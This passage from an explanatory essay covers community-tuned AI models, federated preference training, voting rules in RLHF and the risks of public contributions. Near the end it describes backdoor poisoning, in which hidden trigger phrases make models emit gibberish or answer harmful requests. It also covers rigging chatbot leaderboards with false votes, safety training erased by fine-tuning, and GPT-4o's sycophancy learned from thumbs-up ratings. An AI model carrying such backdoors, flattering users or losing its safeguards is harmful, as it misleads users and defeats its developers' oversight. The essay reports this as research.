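Since *W* never changes, many customised versions can share one copy of the base model (SiliconANGLE, 2025). An operator could store a hundred adapters and load whichever one a user needs.

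The computer scientist Kush Varshney proposed in 2024 that communities build a library of this kind. According to Peter and Devlin, he considers most of the customisation that AI companies offer superficial because it stays within the company's own moral framework. Each community would fine-tune an adapter on examples of its own norms, without needing other communities' consent, and a shared base model would apply it when answering. With one community's adapter, the model might ask what the dying mother wants to know, while with another's it might speak to her eldest son first.

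Peter and Devlin like the proposal but object that Varshney presents it as suitable for everything. The proposal also depends on whoever runs the adapter library. An operator that can refuse adapters has much of the power that Varshney wants to take from AI companies, and one that can't will have to host whatever people upload.

### Three communities that tried something similar

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which ran the public constitution experiment with Anthropic, has since helped several groups shape their own models. The groups wrote their constitutions using a similar Polis vote. CIP's *Community Models* describes a method that doesn't retrain the model. Instead, the model compares each request with the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the constitution's principles and revises it.

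Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that could explain technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English, with local examples. Nigerian digital influencers wanted one that would warn them about ethical red lines and suggest local solutions before outside help. The third group, the Second Life Project, consists of people returning to society after long prison sentences. Therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what clients tell them, so ordinary advice to talk to a professional may put these people at risk. Their constitution required the model to always put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer.

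This last rule is good evidence for the essay's claim about local knowledge, since a company's staff probably wouldn't have thought of it. But all three groups made little use of the models after finishing their constitutions. CIP concludes that people mostly use AI alone and can prompt a leading chatbot to give them what they need. It now recommends collective rules for systems that individuals can't steer, such as a school district's AI tutor or a hospital's triage software.

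That is awkward for Thinking Machines, which holds that prompts don't go deep enough, but it doesn't refute this view, because CIP's models also received their values as text to read. People might have preferred a model trained on the constitution. Researchers could test this inexpensively by giving one copy of Inkling the Second Life constitution to read, training an adapter for another copy on the same constitution, and letting members of the group use both without knowing which is which.

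### Elections and game characters

Peter and Devlin compare two imaginary products to show where separate tuning makes sense. One is a chatbot that helps citizens learn about an election. They would limit it to citing and summarising trusted sources, and have it present a range of reasonable views instead of the view that suits the user. They would consider training it with RLHF because uniform answers would help treat voters alike, though poorer democracies might not be able to afford it. Political parties and citizens would all help design the chatbot, but they would have to settle on one set of rules.

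The other product is a set of video-game characters that players can talk to. Studios often portray marginalised groups badly, partly because they employ few of their members. Peter and Devlin suggest that each group train its own adapter and license it to studios, with the right to withdraw it if a storyline is insulting. They compare this to a Māori community licensing data about itself. The groups wouldn't need to agree with one another, and a faction could leave to make its own version, as "bankers for Bitcoin" split from the bankers in Peter and Devlin's example.

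The two cases differ mainly in who bears the consequences. People who never open the election chatbot still live under the government its users help elect, whereas few people lose anything if a game character speaks as one community thinks it should. By this test, a hospital would need both arrangements. Advice on what to tell the dying mother mostly affects her and her family, so different communities could reasonably have different adapters. A triage system that moves one patient up the queue moves another down, so all patients need the same rules.

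### Training together without sharing data

Many communities would have too little data to train a good adapter alone, and some can't share their data. A clinician's judgement of a model's answer, for instance, may contain confidential details about a patient. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, argue that such groups should train a shared model without pooling their preference data. They call it a vision paper, and most of it is argument.

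They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference data without the separate scoring model that RLHF needs. It compares the model in training with a reference model, usually a copy from before the training began. For a question *x*, a preferred answer *y*₊ and a rejected answer *y*₋, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

−log σ(*h*), where *h* = β [log(π(*y*₊|*x*) / π_ref(*y*₊|*x*)) − log(π(*y*₋|*x*) / π_ref(*y*₋|*x*))].

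Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability under the reference model. The function σ(*h*) = 1/(1 + e^−*h*) turns any number into a probability, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so *h* is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.626.

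In the federated version, each group trains the adapter for a few steps on its own data and sends a central server only the changes. The server averages them, weighting each group by its number of preference pairs, and sends back the result. If a city hospital had 8,000 pairs and four rural clinics had 500 each, the hospital would get 80% of the weight and each clinic would get 5%. Jiang and colleagues hope that joint training will bring in places like a rural hospital in Kenya, but this formula would give such a hospital very little influence.

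The other version has no server. Each group keeps its own copy of the model, regularly mixes in its neighbours' parameters, and takes a training step on its own data:

new θᵢ = Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ θⱼ − η ∇*L*ᵢ(θᵢ).

The θs are the groups' adapter parameters, *W*ᵢⱼ is the share that group *i* takes from group *j*, *L*ᵢ is the loss on group *i*'s data, and η is the step size. With five groups in a ring, each might give its own parameters a weight of one half and each neighbour's a weight of one quarter. What one group learns then spreads gradually round the ring.

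Sending adapters makes this practical for institutions with good internet connections. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Jiang and colleagues estimate that each group would send about 670 megabytes per round. That is about 42 times less than sending the whole model, though elsewhere in the paper they say it is 2,000 times less.

Jiang and colleagues put most stress on reference drift, in which groups end up with different reference models. Suppose the shared model gives an answer a probability of 20%. A group whose reference model gives it 10% will treat the shared model as having moved towards that answer, and a group whose reference gives it 40% will treat it as having moved away. Averaging the two groups' changes then combines two different goals. Jiang and colleagues propose that the server send out the current model every few rounds as everyone's new reference. Without a server,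 each group would use an average of its neighbours' models.

They tested this on a model of 16 million parameters that started with no pretraining, using 120 preference pairs divided among five simulated groups.

| Arrangement | Approximate loss after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| All data in one place | 0.42 |
| Server, references not synchronised | 0.68–0.70 |
| Server, new shared reference every four rounds | 0.62 |
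| No server, each group's reference frozen | 0.55 |
| No server, new reference from neighbours every four rounds | 0.68–0.70 |

An untrained model has a loss of 0.693, so by this measure two of the arrangements learned almost nothing. One of them was the proposed remedy for training without a server, although Jiang and colleagues claim in the main text that the remedies work. They suspect that they changed the references too often. A simpler explanation may be that they measured the loss against the latest reference. Making the current model the new reference returns *h* to about zero and the loss to about 0.693, however much the model has already learned. If they measured the loss this way, it can't fairly compare arrangements that reset the reference with ones that don't. Frozen references also can't drift, so the best of the shared arrangements may have had no drift to correct.

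Jiang and colleagues also tested the models on 60 pairs of answers kept out of training. The model trained on all the data in one place favoured the preferred answer in about 67% of them. Every shared arrangement did worse in a comparison across different levels of privacy noise, which is added because the changes a group sends can reveal something about its data. With so few pairs, chance alone can easily shift a result by six percentage points. The researchers expect the noise to hurt DPO more than ordinary fine-tuning, since DPO learns from the difference between two answers, but their results rose and fell without a clear pattern. They don't present the experiment as evidence that the method is ready to use.

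Even if joint training worked at full size, it would bring back some of the averaging that communities wanted to escape. When two groups rank the same answers in opposite orders, their changes can cancel out and leave a model that suits neither. Jiang and colleagues suggest training some parameters together and giving each group its own adapter. That seems the most promising form of the idea, because clinics could pool what they know about explaining a diagnosis and still differ on whom to tell first.

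### Echo chambers, stereotypes and dissenters

Thinking Machines hopes that many different models will learn from one another. That would do little about the echo chambers that worry Peter and Devlin, because disagreement between models only helps people who use more than one. If CIP is right that people mostly use AI alone, someone whose church or party supplies their model may never encounter the others.

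An adapter can also reduce a community to a caricature. Peter and Devlin discuss a game studio adding together an adapter for elderly people and one for working-class people to try to create an elderly working-class character who is, say, wary of authority. The result might not resemble anyone, and the studio would have an excuse not to ask elderly working-class people. Peter and Devlin want the people concerned to make the adapter themselves, if they wish to appear in the game.

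Letting each community tune its own model doesn't settle who speaks for the community. The bankers for Bitcoin can leave because a second kind of fictional banker harms nobody, and because they can presumably afford the training. But suppose a community's adapter withholds bad news from dying people, and a daughter wants to tell her dying mother the truth. She can't easily train a rival adapter in the week she needs it. She could use an ordinary chatbot, unless the hospital offers only the community's version. The freedom to leave matters more here than the quality of the vote that produced the adapter, and a community could easily protect that freedom by letting any user switch the adapter off.

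### What tuning can undo

Switching off the adapter would also help if tuning had damaged the model's safety training. On FORTRESS, a test of requests about weapons and violence, Inkling scored 78%, narrowly the best of the open-weight models Thinking Machines compared, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 96%. Inkling's score is from before any tuning by users, and when the model was released, Thinking Machines was still studying how tuning on Tinker affects its safety.

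Thinking Machines acknowledges in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* that safeguards may not survive later fine-tuning. Someone might remove them on purpose, or ordinary training might erase them by accident, as it erased much of the effect of the animal-welfare documents. The company also wants to know whether harmless-looking data could change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training. For example, a community that trains a model to be frank about death might also make it careless about suicide, and would have to test for that to find out. In August the company offered researchers up to $50,000 each in Tinker credits to work on such problems.

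In Inkling's model card, Thinking Machines advises anyone who deploys the model to test it themselves for their own users, to filter its inputs and outputs, and not to rely on its refusals alone. This is sensible advice, but a hedge fund can follow it more easily than a group of former prisoners can.

### What if the model no longer needs people?

The essay's argument from knowledge assumes that people will continue to have knowledge that AI systems lack. Hayek argued that no central office can gather all the useful knowledge in an economy, but that doesn't mean the knowledge has to stay in human heads. A model with a year of data from the shop's shelves, its sales records and the model's own conversations with customers might have better knowledge of the shop than the shopkeeper does. The model would still be local, but the shopkeeper would no longer supply much of its knowledge.

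Customisation could even speed this up, because it moves what people know into parameters that their employer owns. Thinking Machines describes how Toyota brought craftsmen back to its production lines in 2014 so that people would have the skill to teach the machines. The example shows that machines needed teachers then, but not what happens to the teachers once the machines have learned. Thinking Machines replies that knowledge keeps changing, so the teaching never ends, and that its own customers do best when they cultivate what makes them distinct. This may hold for a long time in a kitchen, but it seems less certain for a hedge fund's analysts.

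The essay itself warns that governments and companies that need nothing from people lose their reason to care about them. If AI systems come to depend less on people, owning a customised model won't restore anyone's bargaining power, though it may give people a tool that acts on their behalf.

The argument from values is stronger. A patient's wishes count even if she knows less medicine than the model does. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the computer scientist Boaz Barak's blog Windows on Theory, defends decentralisation on similar political grounds. Barak accepts that more computing power will make AI systems far more intelligent than people, which favours ever larger systems with few owners. But he argues that people and legislators can still refuse to let any single party, even a well-behaved AI, take control. On this view, people have to insist on decentralisation, because productivity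 won't bring it about.

### Who would set a common minimum?

Barak also thinks developers can and should train guardrails into models. Thinking Machines currently chooses the guardrails for Inkling, so one company sets the minimum for a project meant to avoid setting values in one place. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to the model and any modified version. The policy bans uses such as making weapons of mass destruction and sexually exploiting children, and forbids removing safeguards for a banned purpose. It also bans spreading demonstrably false claims about scientific consensus where they are likely to cause public harm, which takes more judgement to apply. The company can change the policy at any time, and anyone who keeps using the model is deemed to accept the change.

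The company has limited means of enforcing its usage policy. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* allow it to monitor what customers do on its service but don't require it to, and it can't see what people do with a downloaded copy. It also released Inkling under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence, and a user on its Hugging Face page complained that the extra restrictions are inconsistent with that licence. Somebody has since posted an independent copy, *Inkling*, under the Apache licence with no further restrictions on use. Whether the policy still binds people who download that copy is a legal question, and the answer is unlikely to matter to someone who wants to build a weapon.

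Thinking Machines' main reply is to be careful about what it releases. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* acknowledges that a release can't be reversed, and promises staged releases and "the most open option the evidence supports". The company is also looking for safeguards that survive tuning, and for ways to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Filtering suits community tuning better, because a community can't accidentally expose knowledge that the model never had. But filtering doesn't prevent ordinary unkindness or bad advice, and the developer still decides what counts as dangerous.

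Jiang and colleagues would build the minimum into the joint training. A server could reject changes that made the model less safe, or require every group to train on the same safety data. Where there is no server, they suggest having a small federation of institutions audit the others, but they concede that a network of anonymous participants might have nobody accountable for it. They add, correctly, that central training only makes auditing simpler and doesn't guarantee safety. Simpler auditing still matters a lot when a mistake could spread to every hospital in the network.

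A public body would have a better claim than a company to write the minimum, and the companies that host adapters could test each one against it before letting anyone use it. The minimum would have to be limited to things like nerve agents and the abuse of children, leaving communities to decide matters such as how frank a model should be with the dying. Otherwise they would again be adjusting only the tone of somebody else's values. A group that runs Inkling on its own computers would have no host to test its adapter, so the only dependable minimum for that group is whatever the developer left out of the model before releasing it.

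## Whose values reach the model when contributors disagree?

A community that tunes its own model still has to decide what to do when its members disagree, and a company that takes contributions from everybody has the same problem on a larger scale. In both cases, who takes part determines much of the outcome before any votes are counted.

### Who takes part

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. Most participants held six conversations with AI models, four of which were meant to be about values or controversial subjects. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

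The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because even random groups of 100 participants often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best.

The researchers then simulated letting a small group of Americans choose one model for everybody. Groups of ten were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that the wider population rated poorly. Groups of 100 white people chose slightly better for the whole population on average than representative groups of 100 did, but their choices left non-white people worse off. Even the most popular model, when shown beside three others picked at random, got the top rating from Americans only 45% of the time.

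PRISM's participants were paid, spoke English, and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Volunteers would bring different biases. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models without pay, OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly higher than they did in PRISM. Arena's visitors also ask more about coding, so the gap can't be attributed to volunteering alone, and none of these studies tested the effect of volunteering directly. The effect could still be large. If 10% of the public cares intensely about an issue and is ten times as likely as everyone else to contribute, that group will make up 53% of the contributors. A developer can give extra weight to underrepresented ages or regions, but can't correct for motivation in the same way because no census measures it.

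### The answers people can choose from

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to using a random sample. The researchers, most of whom worked at Meta, had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, matched to the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, two of the answers leaned towards opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning, or personal freedom and security. The third was balanced, and the fourth was a model's default answer.

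In all five countries the typical person was close to the middle, but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. Giving every country its own model would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

The 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested were far more alike. In English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular reasoning and personal freedom, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. This matters because models usually write the answers that annotators compare. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and every answer is secular, a religious annotator can't show that they would have liked some mention of faith. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time. This rose to 60% when they asked the model to write four answers representing diverse values.

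Fine-tuning on the usual sets of answers barely moved a model towards any chosen value, even when 21 models had supplied the answers. After fine-tuning on the more varied sets, models beat their original versions in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Another AI model picked the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn these values but didn't test whether people would like the outcome.

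Zhang and colleagues used the same method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with a separate group of 3,603 paid annotators in the five countries. It contains 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. A developer would learn very little about a panel's values by showing it four versions of the same answer, even if the panel were perfectly representative.

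### How one scoring model combines the votes

Suppose 100 people rank three answers to the question about the dying mother. Answer A is to tell her now, B is to ask her first how much she wants to know, and C is to keep it from her. Forty rank A over B over C, 35 rank C over B over A, and 25 rank B over C over A.

If only first choices counted, A would win with 40 votes, although the other 60 people rank it last. A Borda count uses the whole ranking. With three answers, each person gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last.

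| Answer | First choices | Borda points | Borda points after A's supporters add two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell her now | 40 | 80 | 280 |
| B: ask what she wants to know | 25 | 125 | 245 |
| C: keep it from her | 35 | 95 | 215 |

B wins the Borda count and also beats each rival head to head, by 60 to 40 against A and by 65 to 35 against C. An answer's Borda points are its total votes across its head-to-head contests, so B gets 60 + 65 = 125 points.

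Annotators in RLHF supply such head-to-head votes, and the scoring model ranks the answers as a Borda count would. Under the formula given earlier for turning scores into choices, the best-fitting scores are about 0.61 for B, 0.20 for C and 0 for A. These scores predict that B gets 65% of the votes against A and 60% against C. B actually gets 60% against A and 65% against C, but the total is the same, and the total determines the ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the ranking matches the Borda count for any mixture of annotators, assuming unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of every pair being compared, and a scoring model that can give each answer any score.

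A real scoring model has to judge many answers with one set of parameters, so it can do worse than a Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, describes a proof that a simple scoring model, one that adds up fixed features of each answer, can rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less. The proof doesn't show how common such failures are. Some developers also replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training. This favours the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests, which here is again B.

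B seems a reasonable result, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Borda count tends to favour answers many people find acceptable over those with passionate supporters and opponents, and that critics think this rewards blandness. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects to calling such averaging "democratic", because it smooths over legitimate differences between groups. The objection is only partly fair in this example, as B would win a vote against either alternative. But after RLHF almost every family would get B, even though only a quarter of the people ranked it first.

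### Winning by adding copies

A's supporters can't make A win by lying about their rankings. They already give A as many points as they can, and if all 40 moved B to the bottom, B would still have 85 points to A's 80, and C would win. But they can make A win by adding options. Suppose they submit two near-copies of A with slightly clumsier wording, and everybody ranks both just below A. With five answers, a first place is now worth four points, and A beats B by 280 to 245, even though nobody has changed the order in which they rank A, B and C.

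Each copy adds 100 points to A's score, because everyone prefers A to the copy, but only 60 to B's. A started 45 points behind B and gains 40 on it with each copy, so it needs two copies to take the lead. The copies have to be a little worse than A. If people were split evenly between A and each copy, a copy would add only 50 points to A's score and still add 60 to B's, so adding copies would help B.

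Checking that every contributor to an open submission process is a real person with one vote is therefore not enough, because A's supporters never cast an extra vote. Someone also has to limit how much influence a group can gain by submitting many similar items, as the staff did in Collective Constitutional AI when they merged similar statements. Such limits are even more necessary for midtraining stories, because nobody votes on them and each near-copy gives the model more of the same text to learn from.

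Contributors who add copies of their preferred option can hurt its chances. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) imagine a group choosing between a Chinese restaurant, which 52% prefer, and an Indian one. If somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its votes divide equally, each floor gets 26% of first choices and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Theirs is a position paper and proves no theorem, but they point out that chatbots often produce nearly identical answers, so developers can run into this problem without anyone trying to cheat.

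Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that ordinary training of a scoring model is vulnerable to near-copies of answers and found a version that isn't. It weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so near-copies split one weight between them. Adding an answer close enough to an existing one then changes the existing scores by an arbitrarily small amount. This guarantee holds if annotators judge similar answers similarly, the data covers every pair of answers, and the votes in the data match those of the population.

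The theorem doesn't cover the example above, because everyone clearly prefers A to its copies, but B would still win if the three versions of A shared the weight of one answer. Procaccia and colleagues also tried their method on descriptions of Paris, using a language model both to write them and to simulate annotators who cared about food, art or romance. When they added near-copies, the topic that the ordinary scoring model scored highest switched from romance to art, while the weighted model's scores hardly changed. They built this case to show the problem, so it can't be used to estimate how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

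The weak point is the measure of similarity, which somebody has to choose. A developer who measured similarity by wording could merge "Tell her today" with "Don't tell her today", because they differ by only one word. The people who lost their separate option might never notice.

### How strongly people feel

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college in the United States. Suppose 80 students each lose one point of benefit from reading about the grants, and 20 each gain 50 points. Including the information benefits students by 9.2 points on average, but they would vote against it 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues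 proved that no fixed method can always rank answers by average benefit using comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

How much benefit can be lost this way? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the highest average benefit that a model could have provided, divided by the average benefit that the method achieves, in the worst case. They put each person's benefit from an answer between 0 and 1. They assume that people choose by the same formula as before, with benefits in place of scores and the difference between them multiplied by a number β. A higher β means that people's choices follow their preferences more reliably. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

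(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

for some populations. With β = 5, this is about 2.5, so even the best method might provide only 40% of the benefit that was possible.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit, so no method can do better in the worst case. It looks for a mix of answers that would at least tie with any other mix in a head-to-head vote. RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad when β is large and the model can move freely away from its starting point. Developers usually keep the model close to that point, and then RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, or even be unlimited if the two answers in each comparison are not chosen independently.

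These are worst cases for a single question with plenty of data, so they don't show that RLHF serves actual users badly. They also depend on the assumption that one person's benefit can be added to another's. Still, they give a reason to prefer Nash learning when people disagree. In the example of the dying mother, Nash learning would choose B with or without the two copies, because B wins every head-to-head vote. Halpern and colleagues caution that only exact duplicates are sure to leave its result unchanged. Near-duplicates can change it, however close they are.

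Asking people for more information would help. According to Halpern and colleagues, under some conditions two comparisons per person can be enough to work out what types of people make up the population. Ratings like PRISM's directly record how strongly people feel, but they give people a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. The third person can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. The median would stay at 6, but only because it ignores how strongly people feel, which the ratings were collected to measure.

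A developer can at least find out which questions are contested. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained scoring models that estimate a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested the models on a mix of judgements about helpfulness and judgements about harmlessness, without telling the models which were which. The answers explained 53% of the variation in scores when the two kinds were mixed, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The same method might reveal where two communities disagree, though this test mixed two sets of instructions rather than two communities.

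### What a minority gets

Majority rule is easy to explain and to check. If the only choices in the example were telling the mother and keeping it from her, keeping it from her would win by 60 to 40. After RLHF, the model would almost never give the answer the 40 preferred. A religious group that makes up a tenth of users could lose this way on every question where it disagrees with everyone else.

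Developers could instead accept only statements that opposed groups both support. Collective Constitutional AI used a version of this, and the social network X uses a related formula for its Community Notes. A minority that forms one of the groups can block rules it opposes, but it can't win protections that the majority dislikes. A smaller minority that the software places in a larger group can't block anything. In the example, both sides might accept B. If they didn't, the developer would have to choose.

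A model could also show several answers side by side. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model Overton-pluralistic if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question, after the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. The family would read the case for telling the mother, for asking her and for waiting. Minority views would appear even if most contributors disagreed with them, unless whoever defined "reasonable" had left them out. This works for advice but not when a model has to act. An AI agent writing to the mother on the hospital's behalf must either mention the diagnosis or leave it out.

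The *Roadmap* also describes distributional pluralism, in which the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Based on first choices, 40% of families would hear A, 25% B and 35% C. Every opinion would get its fair share of the answers, but the advice a family received would depend on chance rather than on anything about the mother.

In steerable pluralism, the remaining kind in the *Roadmap*, the user or the situation determines the model's perspective. People in a minority then get answers that suit them, but *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that a model can represent every view across the population while repeating each user's beliefs back to them. This brings back the risk of echo chambers, and the minority's arguments would not reach anyone else.

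Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, offer a more exact way to serve different groups by extending Nash learning so that the worst-case limit holds for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had, on average, a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. This means it got roughly 93% of the satisfaction that the best single mix of coffees could have given it, up from 78%.

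Someone has to name the groups before training, and a group that nobody names gets no guarantee of its own. The system also needs data on which groups each user belongs to, and people may not want to reveal this if the groups are defined by religion or illness. The developer would have to collect about 100 times as many comparisons in total to give a guarantee to a group that makes up 1% of users as to give the same guarantee to the whole population.

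None of these arrangements protects the mother, who has no vote and isn't the user. A short list of rights that no vote or setting can override could protect her. For example, the list could say that the model must not lie to a patient who asks about her own diagnosis. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes the general case for such protections by drawing on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought judges should pay less attention to the majority's wishes when minority rights are at stake. It adds that models need higher principles for weighing values against one another, since a list can't settle every conflict.

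A floor can hurt minorities too. In some communities, the family hears a diagnosis first and decides what to tell the patient. A floor that includes a right to the truth would stop the model from following that custom. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what each such limit rules out, who set it, and whether it silences some populations more than others. This is a good test for a floor, and a short list of limits is more likely to pass it than a long one.

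### Who picks the rule?

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which each option wins under a different well-known voting rule. No voting rule is perfect. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied ways of combining any set of individual rankings into one group ranking. He required that the group prefer one option to another whenever all its members do, and that its ranking of any two options depend only on how members rank those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only method that always satisfies both conditions is to let one person decide everything. The two copies of A reversed the group's ranking of A and B, although nobody's own ranking of the two had changed, because the voting rule violated the second condition.

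At present developers pick the rule, and some may not realise that pooling their preference data amounts to choosing something close to a Borda count. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, say they would prefer many legitimate centres of oversight, with users and communities deciding what their models should aim for. They warn that a model built to improve people's lives becomes paternalistic if it steers users by values they can't see. This is a strong argument for letting people choose whether to see several answers side by side or one from a particular perspective. The floor of rights, like the common minimum for community-tuned models, is better left to a public body, because a user who wanted to deceive the mother would switch it off if they could.

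For everything in between, a developer could announce its counting rule before collecting votes and publish the individual judgements afterwards, without names. Outsiders could then recount them under other rules and see which answers would have changed. PRISM and Community Alignment already make this possible because they record which judgements came from the same person. Community Alignment also includes 2,582 sets of answers that at least ten people judged. An older Anthropic dataset of 169,352 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons doesn't link judgements to annotators, so nobody can use it to check whether the same minority kept losing.

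## How can contributions from strangers be checked?

Publishing the individual judgements lets outsiders recount them, but a recount can't show whether real people made the judgements or whether a model should learn from them. A developer that accepts alignment data from the public faces three risks: someone may submit text meant to damage the model, one person may pose as many to gain influence, and honest people may give feedback that teaches the model something nobody wanted.

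### Hostile text

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Earlier studies assumed that a poisoner controls a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and otherwise behave normally. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training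 text.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers trained models to answer harmful requests when a hidden phrase was present. Whether this worked depended on the number of planted examples, even when the number of ordinary examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

A saboteur can use 250 documents to train a model to respond to a rare phrase in a particular way, whereas Tice and colleagues made stories and articles about good AI 1% of their training text. The saboteur probably needs so few because almost nothing else in the data shows the model what to do after that phrase. A story about a considerate assistant competes with everything else the model has read about AI. If so, well-meaning volunteers need many more documents than a saboteur to have an effect.

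These experiments don't show that anyone could sabotage a finished product this way, because Souly and colleagues did not test whether the habits planted in pretraining survive developers' later safety training. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of these habits. More complicated behaviour, such as subtly favouring a political party, may take more documents. Still, a collection of a million stories that is 99.97% sound contains 300 bad ones, so a low percentage of bad stories shouldn't reassure a curator.

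### One person posing as many

Public rankings of AI models provide the best evidence on open voting. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the same formula that developers use to train scoring models for RLHF. A high rank brings publicity and customers, so companies have a motive to cheat.

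Hiding the models' names gives little protection. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that simple software could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. In a simulation, moving the fifth-placed model to first took about 3,100 false votes. Casting them would have taken about 206,000 conversations, because the site seldom shows any particular model. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an easier method. The models' scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can also help the chosen model. This way, adding a few hundred false votes to 1.7 million real ones could improve a model's rank.

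The newest of these studies, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), tested several ways to manipulate a ranking of 55 models built from more than 100,000 votes. False votes equal to a tenth of the total could lift a model by up to 20 places, and less than 2% was enough for a rise of two or three places. Adding copies of a well-chosen rival, a method related to the trick with near-copies of an answer, lifted one model by 15 places. Another method needs no false votes. A model's supporters ask questions only in a language that it handles unusually well, then vote for whichever answer is better. The ranking would mislead even if every voter were a real person with one account and an honest opinion. Together, the methods could move a model by up to 45 places.

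All of this happened in simulations, and in January 2025 Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempt to rig its ranking. Rankings are also sensitive to small changes in the votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues changed the site's top model by removing 0.003% of the votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) reports that well-chosen changes to fewer than 1% of votes can alter first place on major rankings. When two models have nearly equal scores, a very small change in the votes can reorder them while changing little else.

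A scoring model for RLHF seems safer in this respect, since swapping two equally good answers does no harm. But RLHF can make a model give the slightly more popular answer almost every time. If opinion is almost evenly split between telling the dying mother at once and waiting, a few false votes could decide which advice nearly every family gets.

### Honest feedback that teaches the wrong thing

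On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. By that Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. If two users asked about the dying mother, such a model might praise one for deciding to hide the diagnosis and the other for deciding to reveal it.

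User ratings contributed to the model's flattery. OpenAI had begun to reward the model for answers that earned a thumbs-up and penalise it for those that earned a thumbs-down. Each click may have been sincere, but people often like to hear that they are right, and a model trained on enough of these clicks learns to agree with them. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes, including the use of fresher data and of the model's memory of past conversations, together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. This was the company's early assessment, and it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

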